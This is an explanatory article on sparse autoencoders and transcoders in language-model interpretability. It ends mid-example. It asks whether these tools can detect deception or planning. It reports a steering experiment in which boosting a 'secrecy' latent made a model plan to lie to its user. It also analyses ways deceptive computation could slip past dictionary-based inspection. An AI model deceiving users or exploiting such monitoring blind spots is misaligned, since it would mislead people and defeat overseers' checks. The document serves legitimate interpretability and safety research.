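# What sparse dictionary learning can miss in a language model's computation

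## How sparse dictionaries describe a model, and four ways they can miss something

Sparse dictionary learning describes the internal state of a neural network at one moment and one place in the network. It approximates that state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned list, called the dictionary. The best-known version for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1990s research that broke natural images into simple components and compared these with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. The method's use on language models began to grow rapidly in 2023.

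Much of the interest in sparse dictionaries comes from safety. A model that deceived people strategically might behave well in every test, so researchers would like to inspect its internal state directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) describes the field's "ambitious dream" of completely listing what a model represents and using that list to guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive. But if multi-step planning or deception can happen in a form that the dictionary does not pick up, finding no sign of them in the dictionary does little to rule them out.

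### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and pass it through a stack of layers. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model that researchers often study. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to one another through it.

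Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. With h for its vectors, and leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines a weight, and the weights for each query sum to one. For each query, the head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream of the token the query came from. The table of weights is called the attention pattern. Each layer runs many heads in parallel.

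An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. A dictionary describes activations. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, whether in the residual stream or inside a component.

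### Neurons, superposition and directions

Trying to understand a network one neuron at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an analyst learns little from knowing that it is active. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic.

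The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a variable that the model is supposed to represent, such as "this text is in French", and the superposition hypothesis holds that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-off features share a single number. One pushes it to +1 and the other to −1. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are on, because they then cancel to zero. If each feature is on independently one time in a hundred, both are on once in ten thousand inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. The error is this small because the features are sparse, meaning that few are present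 at once. A purely linear decoder recovers at most half the variance, however rare the features are.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four mutually exclusive situations, each with its own correct answer. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires in two situations, even without superposition.

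If features are not neurons, they might be directions in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every feature is one-dimensional. Each feature is a direction, and an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by one number for how strongly the feature is present. The weak form holds only that some features work this way, so others may be different, such as curved representations of days or dates. Sparse dictionaries are built on the strong form. Training still produces a dictionary when the strong form is false, because it fits the best sparse sum it can find whether or not the model is organised that way.

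### The sparse autoencoder, with a small example

An SAE is a small separate network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z measures how active it is. Together they make a latent. Shi and colleagues prefer that word to "feature" because an analyst still has to show that a latent matches something the model represents.

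Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise, over a very large sample of activations,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Designers would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They also fix the columns of D at length one or include their lengths in the penalty. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making z tiny and D large.

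For example, a dictionary for activations of two numbers might have three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, b and c are zero, and λ is 1. The activation x = (2, 0) then gives raw scores of 2, −1 and −1. ReLU leaves z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0), which matches x exactly. The loss is 0 + 2 = 2.

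Lowering the first latent's constant to −0.5 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but reduces the loss. With this change, z₁ falls to 1.5 and the reconstruction becomes (1.5, 0), so the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. The sparsity penalty thus makes the SAE reconstruct a correctly found feature at less than its true strength, an effect called shrinkage.

Interference appears when two features are present together. With the constants back at zero and the first two features at strength 2, x = 2d₁ + 2d₂ = (1, 1.73). The raw scores are 1, 1 and −2, so the correct two latents are active, but each at half its true strength, and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), half of x. If all three features are equally strong, their directions cancel and x = (0, 0), the same as for no features at all. Shi and colleagues point out that, for this arrangement, no decoder of any kind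 can tell these two cases apart. The model's later layers cannot recover the difference from this activation either, so it would be unfair to count such a case against the dictionary.

Real dictionaries have thousands to millions of latents. Newer designs change how latents switch on but otherwise use much the same equations. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active latents and avoids shrinkage.

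### Transcoders

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but not the step that produced it. A transcoder is a sparse network with an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its latents stand in for the MLP's computation. This makes connections between latents easier to trace. If a transcoder latent in one layer feeds an active latent in a later layer directly through the residual stream, its contribution is its activity times a fixed number that an analyst can compute from the transcoders' weights. The path between SAE latents on either side of an MLP runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the connection changes with every input.

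Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use these transcoders to draw graphs of how a model reaches a particular answer, holding the attention patterns fixed at the values the model computed.

### How a latent gets its label

A trained latent is a direction and a column of numbers, without a name. Researchers usually name it by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. When there are millions of latents, they use a language model to identify what the texts share.

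Cunningham and colleagues describe a typical procedure, adapted from earlier work on neurons. They ran 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, through the model and recorded a latent's activity on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments with the highest activity, and it proposed an explanation. GPT-3.5 then received only the explanation and predicted the latent's activity on ten other fragments, five that activated the latent strongly and five drawn at random. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries give a fair idea of the quality of the explanations. Three of these explanations were "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", which scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references", which scored 0.19, and "actions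 performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11, worse than chance.

The method's weakness is that people and models find patterns very easily. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that scored highest along individual coordinates of the model's activations, 82 per cent of the sets that scored highest along random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets picked at random. The patterns were in the texts, but finding one was not evidence that the direction was special to the model. Predicting activity on fresh text, as the scoring step does, is a better check. Changing the latent and watching the model's behaviour is better still, because only that tests what the model does with the direction.

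### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 argued for SAEs with results from small models. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The latents got higher label scores than the model's own coordinates, random directions or the output of standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. They also edited the model's state as it completed sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and needed to change fewer latents than principal components to shift the predicted name by the same amount. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They split those neurons into 4,096 latents, most of which were much easier to interpret than the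 neurons.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that the method could be scaled to a commercial model by training three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Korean and Greek text, and also in pictures, though the dictionary's training data contained no images. Setting it to ten times its maximum activity made the model describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of error in computer code, and increasing its activity on correct code made the model output a false error message.

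The striking findings for safety were latents for which the most strongly activating texts concerned deception, secrecy, flattery and seeking power. Increasing the secrecy latent's activation caused the model to plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. These were selected cases with hand-tuned settings, and they show that such latents can influence behaviour. The experiments did not test how reliably the latents would be active if the model deceived someone unprompted.

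The researchers reported gaps in their own dictionaries. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Sonnet, and estimated that finding the rest with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. About 65 per cent of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The model could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. They suspected that some features are spread across several layers, so that a dictionary for one layer captures only part of each, and that others are represented in combinations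 of attention heads. They also had no ground truth to check against, and in the abstract of a later version they write that they lack "rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

### Lost, scattered, misread, outside the input

The missing boroughs show that "missing" can mean several things. The team took the five most active latents on the last token of each borough's name, had a language model explain each latent, and asked a person whether any explanation picked out that borough. A borough could fail this test because the dictionary had left it out, because several broader latents identified it jointly, or because a good latent for it had a poor explanation or ranked sixth in activity. Someone who says that a dictionary cannot capture a model's plans could mean any of these things or something else, and each needs different evidence.

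Information is *lost* when it is in the activation but not in the active latents. A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using many latents at once, so the SAE tends to leave out rare or faint information. Researchers can test for this with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on labelled examples to read one property. They train one probe on the raw activations and another on the latents. If the first works and the second does not, the dictionary has dropped something, or at least made it unreadable to a linear probe. A probe can also fail on the raw activations even when the information is there. In the example of two features sharing one number, both features were present, but a linear readout recovered only half of each.

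Information is *scattered* when the latents hold it only in combination, so no single latent reveals it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a latent for "large non-capital city" and a latent for "in New York state" would together be enough to specify. A probe on all the latents would find the city, but a person reading through a list of their labels would not. Researchers can detect scattering by comparing how well the single best latent predicts a property with how well many latents predict it together.

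Information is *misread* when a latent carries it but the label or the analyst's interpretation is wrong. Labels built from the texts that activate a latent most strongly are prone to this error, because they can miss other things that activate it. For example, the Sonnet dictionary has a latent labelled "treacherous turns", whose top texts include complaints about online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. It is unclear what it would mean for that latent to be active while the model itself is working on a task. Templeton and colleagues warn of the same gap when they distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. The remedy is to test the label on new kinds of text, including text where it predicts that the latent will be inactive, and to alter the latent and see whether behaviour changes as the label implies. Better reconstruction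 does not help, because the latent already carries the information.

The last case is information *outside the input*. A residual-stream SAE receives what the attention heads wrote to a token. It doesn't receive the attention pattern that determined which tokens the heads read from, the weights that determined how that pattern was computed, or the activations at other tokens. Searching the latents therefore can't test for a computation that takes place in any of these. Researchers have to intervene on the attention pattern or the weights, or follow the computation across tokens, and see what changes.

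Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the others. Shi and colleagues make a related point by ranking six claims about a feature from weakest to strongest. A latent can satisfy one claim but not the next. The weakest claim is that some decoder can read the feature from the activation. Stronger claims are that a method has found the right direction, that the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, and that changing the feature changes behaviour by the expected route. The strongest is that the account correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to.

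### Structural limits

A dictionary can miss something because it is too small or badly trained, or because no dictionary of its kind could have captured it. The second is a structural limit, which would remain even with more latents, more data and better training. Dictionaries of the kind considered here take an activation and express either that activation or an MLP's output as a sparse sum of fixed directions.

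Shrinkage is not structural, since TopK training avoids it. The missing boroughs are probably not structural either. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept gets its own latent depends closely on how often it occurs in the training text, and that larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. By their estimate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Training one that large may take too much compute for years, so for anyone who has to vet a model now, the limit might as well be structural, but more efficient training would ease it. The absence of attention patterns from an SAE's input is clearly structural, because adding latents does not add anything to the input. A different tool might still read those patterns easily.

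In most cases, it is harder to tell whether a miss is structural. One poor dictionary doesn't show that it is, and neither does a reconstruction error curve that seems to level off, since the real levelling-off may come at sizes larger than anyone has trained. A convincing case needs an argument for why a larger dictionary would not help. The natural place to look for one is the method's assumptions, because adding latents does not make an assumption true of a model in which it is false. Shi and colleagues list five: features are linear directions, each feature needs only one dimension, few features are active at once, each feature lies within a single layer, and the activations contain enough information to distinguish the true dictionary from its rivals.

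## What the mathematics allows a sparse code to recover

Suppose the assumptions hold, so that every activation is a sum of a few fixed directions and the dictionary contains exactly those directions. Infinitely many codes z still add up to the same activation x, because the dictionary has more latents than x has dimensions. A list of active latents reliably describes the model only if no other equally sparse code fits x and the SAE finds the right one.

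### When a sparse code is unique

Let n be the number of dimensions, m the number of latents and k the number of active latents. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) sets out the classical argument. If two different codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, so the directions of the latents on which they differ can cancel out. Let s be the size of the smallest set of dictionary directions that can cancel out. The two codes must then have at least s active latents between them. A code with k < s/2 is therefore the sparsest one for its activation, and every other code for that activation has more than s/2 active latents.

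Computing s for a large dictionary means searching through an enormous number of subsets, but there is a cheaper test that uses only the overlaps between pairs. Let μ be the largest overlap, meaning the largest absolute cosine between the directions of two different latents. In any set of p directions that cancel, take the one with the largest weight. The other p − 1 directions have to offset it, and each can contribute at most μ times as much, so p must be at least 1 + 1/μ. A sparse code is therefore unique whenever

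k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Take a dictionary of 65,536 latents for activations with 4,096 dimensions. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a result called the Welch bound limits how small their largest overlap can be:

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))) = √(61,440 / (4,096 × 65,535)) ≈ 0.0151

At best, then, 1/μ is about 66.1 and k must be below 33.5, so the guarantee covers at most 33 active latents. SAEs in use often have 64 to 256. SAEs with smaller dictionaries can also exceed their limit. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on activations with 768 dimensions and kept 40 latents active, although the same formula gives a limit of 15 for a dictionary of that size.

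Learned dictionaries have a higher μ than the Welch bound, which assumes that the directions are spread out as evenly as possible. The value of μ depends only on the worst pair of latents, and 65,536 latents form about two billion pairs. SAEs also tend to learn pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions, because a latent's activity cannot be negative, so a variable with two ends needs a latent for each. One such pair pushes μ close to 1, and the guarantee then covers only one active latent.

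However, the guarantee is very pessimistic, because it is a sufficient condition that allows for the worst possible combination of latents. Bruckstein and colleagues note that it can never cover much more than √n/2 active entries, which is 32 here. For a dictionary of random directions, s is n + 1, so codes with up to n/2 active entries, or 2,048 here, are unique.

Even a unique sparsest code can be hard to find. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is expected to solve every case. When the number of active latents is below the limit set by μ, two standard methods always find the code. One is greedy and repeatedly adds the latent that best explains what is left of the activation. The other minimises the code's total activity. Above that limit, compressed sensing gives a weaker guarantee, for random dictionaries, that minimising total activity recovers every code with k active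 entries if n is at least some constant times k log(m/k). For k = 256 and m = 65,536, k log(m/k) is about 1,420, well below n = 4,096. Recovery at the sparsity of real SAEs is therefore plausible, but it depends on the constant, and a learned dictionary is not random.

### States that vary in too many directions at once

These results assume that the activation has a sparse code, but some activations have none. A given set of k latents can only represent points in the k-dimensional subspace that their directions span, and another set of k latents spans another subspace. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes sparse codes as a union of these subspaces.

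Suppose that part of the model's state varies freely in r directions at once, and that r is greater than k. Each flat space intersects this r-dimensional region in a slice of at most k dimensions, which has no volume, like a sheet of zero thickness in a room. There are finitely many slices, so together they also have no volume, and almost every state lies outside all of them. A million latents with two active at a time give about half a trillion planes, yet a point picked at random in the room still misses every one. Adding latents adds planes, but the planes still have no volume, so the limit can only be removed by allowing more latents to be active at once.

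The limit applies to exact reproduction, and a dictionary can still get close. If one latent is active at a time and the state can point in any direction in a plane, twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart put every state within 15 degrees of some latent. The squared error is then at most 7 per cent of the state's squared length. The same accuracy in ten dimensions takes at least 1.4 million latents, because each one covers a far smaller share of the possible directions. Allowing several active latents greatly reduces the number needed, so a large dictionary might approximate a moderately dense state quite well. But training minimizes squared error, which doesn't account for how later layers use the part of the state that the dictionary drops.

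The number r counts quantities that vary independently, and it has little to do with how many neurons or concepts are involved. A plan that appears in all 4,096 entries of the vector still occupies one direction if its parts always vary in proportion to one another, so one latent can represent it.

Planning would be a dense state if the model represented hundreds of possible continuations at one token, each with its own independently changing score. Strategic deception would be dense if the model separately represented more quantities than there are available latents, such as the listener's beliefs, the claims the listener could check and the ways each lie might fail. The k latents also have to represent the topic, the grammar and everything else in the activation, so fewer than k are left for a strategy. If the model has already selected one goal, a latent or two may be enough to represent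 it. A model could also spread a complicated plan over many tokens, each with its own k latents. The mathematics allows all of these possibilities, so experiments are needed to find out which of them describes real models.

### Finding the best code in one pass

An SAE can fail to recover a sparse code even when that code exists, is unique and uses the right dictionary. Classical sparse coding runs a new search for each activation, while an SAE's encoder computes each code in one step, which is much faster. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation. More training can improve a badly trained encoder, but O'Neill and colleagues prove that it cannot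 make a one-layer encoder expressive enough.

To prove this, suppose that the encoder correctly recovers every code with one or two active features, and ignore the constants. When feature i is present alone, its raw score must equal its strength. When features i and j are both present, the raw scores add up, because everything before the ReLU is linear. The score for i is then its own strength plus whatever j contributes, and this total must still equal the strength of i, so j must contribute zero. The same holds for every pair, so the encoder would have to keep all m features perfectly separate, which takes m dimensions when the activation has only n.

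This caused the error in the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart. The only code for x = (1, 1.73) with at most two active latents and no negative entries is (2, 2, 0), but the encoder returned (1, 1, 0) because each active feature lowered the other's score by 1.

The theorem's standard is very strict, since it requires exact recovery of every possible combination of features. But O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work proved that an encoder recovers the right latents with high probability if the codes are drawn at random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. A one-layer encoder could therefore do well on typical activations and fail on unusual combinations of features, which would be a problem for anyone looking for rare strategic behaviour.

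The fault lies in the encoder, so an analyst can keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a search, or train an encoder with more layers. O'Neill and colleagues trained an encoder with one hidden layer on GPT-2 Small. Its reconstruction error was 0.055, against 0.061 for a standard SAE, and it used 31 active latents on average instead of 36. Explanations of its latents were also better at picking out the texts that activate each latent, with a median score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.6 for the SAE.

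Bricken and colleagues cautioned that stronger encoders might extract features that the model itself does not use. A good label for a latent doesn't show that the model uses it, because the latent can follow a real pattern in the text that no later layer uses.

### What a linear read-out can reach

Mathematics also partly determines what the model can read from an activation. A neuron in the next layer reads the activation through a weighted sum, as a latent's encoder does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features as directions, with up to k of them active at once, and keep all of them readable.

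The width needed to recover k active features out of m depends heavily on the decoder. With any decoder allowed, compressed sensing shows that a width on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. If the decoder is linear, so that a single weighted sum must recover each feature to within a fixed error, the width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and a width on the order of k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width that is enough for a nonlinear decoder, but roughly quadruples the width required for a linear one.

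The k² factor comes from interference. In the worst case, the other active features all push a read-out in the same direction, so with k features active, the overlap between any two feature directions can be at most about 1/k of the permitted error. The number of dimensions needed to fit m directions with overlaps that small grows with the inverse square of the overlap, and therefore with k². Garg and colleagues' lower bound shows that no arrangement of the directions needs far fewer dimensions.

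For 64 active features out of 65,536, k log(m/k) is about 440 and k² log m is about 45,000, leaving out the constants. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. The constants could change both figures considerably, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a layer may be able to hold combinations of features that some nonlinear decoder could recover and no linear read-out could.

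Adding a constant and a ReLU to the weighted sum hardly helps. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for read-outs of this form when features are either on or off and k is below √m. The result therefore applies both to an SAE's encoder and to any single neuron in the model's next layer. To use information that a one-layer encoder cannot read, the model would have to combine several neurons or several layers. How much that would help is still open, since Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders, cooperation between layers and features that are not stored linearly to future work. Their bounds also cover every combination of k features, while a model only has to handle the combinations that occur.

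One of their constructions shows that linear read-outs can work even when μ is large. They give all the feature directions a large shared component, which makes any two nearly parallel, and choose read-out directions that barely respond to that component. The read-outs then recover every sparse combination with a small error, although the guarantee based on μ would cover only one active feature.

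### Whether two training runs agree

In practice, training has to find the dictionary as well as the codes. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Meeting this definition doesn't show that the SAE has recovered the model's features, because the runs could both be wrong in the same way. If two runs disagree, however, at least one has failed to recover them.

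Even a stable dictionary may not determine which latents activate. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs activations equally well but activates different latents on some of them. The uniqueness results above apply to exact sums, and allowing an SAE some reconstruction error makes more such alternatives possible.

They also prove that two runs of dictionary learning agree, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, if several strong conditions hold. The reconstruction error must be small on practically every activation. For any two activations, the directions of all the latents active on either one must be close to perpendicular to each other. The strengths of active latents must vary freely enough. Latents must also occur in varied enough combinations that, for each latent, some pairs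 of activations share that latent and no other.

Nested features violate the condition on combinations. If a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent both worked as labelled, any two activations with "labrador" active would also have "dog" active. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce a dictionary containing both.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement on Pythia-160M, from the same family of open models as Pythia-70M. They compared the sets of latents that two runs activated on the same token, and divided the number of shared latents by the number that appeared in at least one set. For a standard TopK SAE with 40 active latents, the average was 0.398, or about 23 shared latents out of 40. Letting latents take negative values raised the average to 0.631, or about 31 out of 40. A version with a five-step encoder and a training penalty on overlapping directions had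 the lowest reconstruction error, but its agreement was only 0.375, even though the same design had made codes almost perfectly repeatable on synthetic data.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulties in optimisation. But Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of 4,096 directions, in which case there may be no single right code for the runs to converge on. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

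### What the training objective rewards

Perfect training would not necessarily recover the model's features either. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives necessary but not sufficient conditions for a dictionary to minimise squared error plus a penalty on total activity, assuming an ideal encoder with no amortisation gap. The conditions rule out some dictionaries but do not determine which one training will reach.

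One condition for recovery is that no feature occurs only when another does. Suppose that "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular directions and that a text about a labrador contains one unit of each. Two latents that match these features have a total activity of 2, while a single latent pointing midway between them reproduces the activation with a strength of 1.41. Since labradors never occur without dogs, the dictionary can point its "labrador" latent in the midway direction and leave its "dog" latent inactive on labradors without reconstructing anything less accurately. This is called feature absorption, and better training will not prevent it, because it lowers the loss that training minimises.

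In wide dictionaries, the same arithmetic favours narrower and narrower latents. When two unrelated features happen to occur together, a dictionary with spare latents can reduce the penalty by adding a third latent for the pair. Dorrell shows that in the limit, the best solution gives each training activation its own latent, except that activations on the same ray from a common centre share one. Practical dictionaries are nowhere near that wide, but the result means that adding latents does not bring a dictionary steadily closer to a list of the model's features. A general property such as "the model is hiding something" could be split across many latents for particular situations. The calculation does not carry over directly to TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on total activity, but fixing the number of active latents also favours using one latent in place of two.

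Dorrell finds that an optimal dictionary of limited width can leave a signal in the reconstruction error if, for each latent, the signal varies widely while that latent is inactive. This condition is easier to meet when the signal is fainter or the penalty is heavier. If a signal appears only when a particular latent is active, it cannot stay in the error, and the optimal dictionary merges it into that latent. A faint strategic signal that appears independently of the subject could therefore be lost, while one that appears only with a single subject could be misread as part of that subject. A wider dictionary might have room for a separate latent in the first case, but in the second case the pressure to merge the signal with the subject remains.

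Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on text from the training dataset. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a latent that had responded to occasional French loan words became active so often that it was active whenever a more specific grammatical latent was. A dictionary that is optimal for ordinary web text may therefore fit unusual text poorly, including the rare text on which a model plans or deceives, and checking these conditions is an easy way to find out.

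## Missed, split and absorbed features

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so nobody can count how many a dictionary has found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by generating synthetic activations from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The activations were therefore sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes.

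The team trained four SAE designs on this data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. TopK gives every activation exactly 20 latents, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so some activations get more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, and a Matryoshka SAE trains several dictionaries nested inside one another.

### A test with known answers

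When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

Real concepts vary widely in how often they occur, so the team repeated the test with features whose frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

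A dictionary can reconstruct well while missing many features, because a few common features make up most of what it has to reconstruct. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. Once a dictionary has found those 43 per cent, learning the remaining 1,800 features would improve its reconstruction very little.

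These recovery rates are not estimates for real models. The compressed-sensing quantity k log(m/k) is about 101 here, and the activations have only 100 dimensions, so the test is much more crowded than a typical residual stream. The test is also too easy in one way, because its features occur independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran a second test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. Again, TopK came closest to the true features, and explained variance was a poor guide to how well features were recovered. BatchTopK with 100 active latents explained 89 per cent of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was only 0.49.

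This experiment missed features because either the training or the one-step encoder failed to reach a better solution, not because of a structural limit. A better solution existed, since the true dictionary has exactly 3,200 directions and would have left almost no error with ideal codes.

Training for longer may not be enough. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 plain ReLU SAEs on activations built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary, and even in the best setting only 3.6 per cent of features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. However, these SAEs were barely sparse. Those with 256 latents averaged between 75 and 123 active latents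 per activation, counting even very faint activity, although each activation contained at most about eight features. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything without finding the sparse description.

### Partly random dictionaries

With real activations, researchers have to judge a dictionary by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures by training SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and comparing them with SAEs in which some parts stayed random. One version had random, fixed decoder directions, so training adjusted only the encoder and the constants. In another, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had a random, fixed encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

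The best of these partly random dictionaries scored close to the fully trained ones. On interpretability, again measured by how well the labels predict activity, they scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. On probing, which measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment or the language of a text, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The editing test replaces some latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. The scores on that test were 0.73 and 0.72.

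The best scores came from different versions, as the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents show:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the other versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better on probing in 21 of the 30 and on editing in 20.

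The version that did best on editing is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, and training can point that part anywhere. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When only the decoder is random, training can still shape what activates each latent, which is what the interpretability and probing scores measure. The random encoder is a stricter test of interpretability, and about 30 per cent of its latents still scored above 0.7.

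A convincing "deception" latent could therefore be one of tens of thousands of fairly arbitrary patterns, a few of which happen to match something a person can name. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict against SAEs, and they recommend reporting results for partly random SAEs alongside those for any new design.

### How a general latent gets holes

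As a dictionary grows, one latent often gives way to several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a smaller dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting can be harmless if the narrower latents are easy to find and together cover the original concept. It can also happen because the model stores a concept along a curve instead of a line.

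Feature absorption, as in the earlier example of dogs and labradors, is harder to notice. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "snake" are perpendicular unit vectors, s and v. If we ignore everything else, the activation is s on the word "sun" and s + v on "snake".

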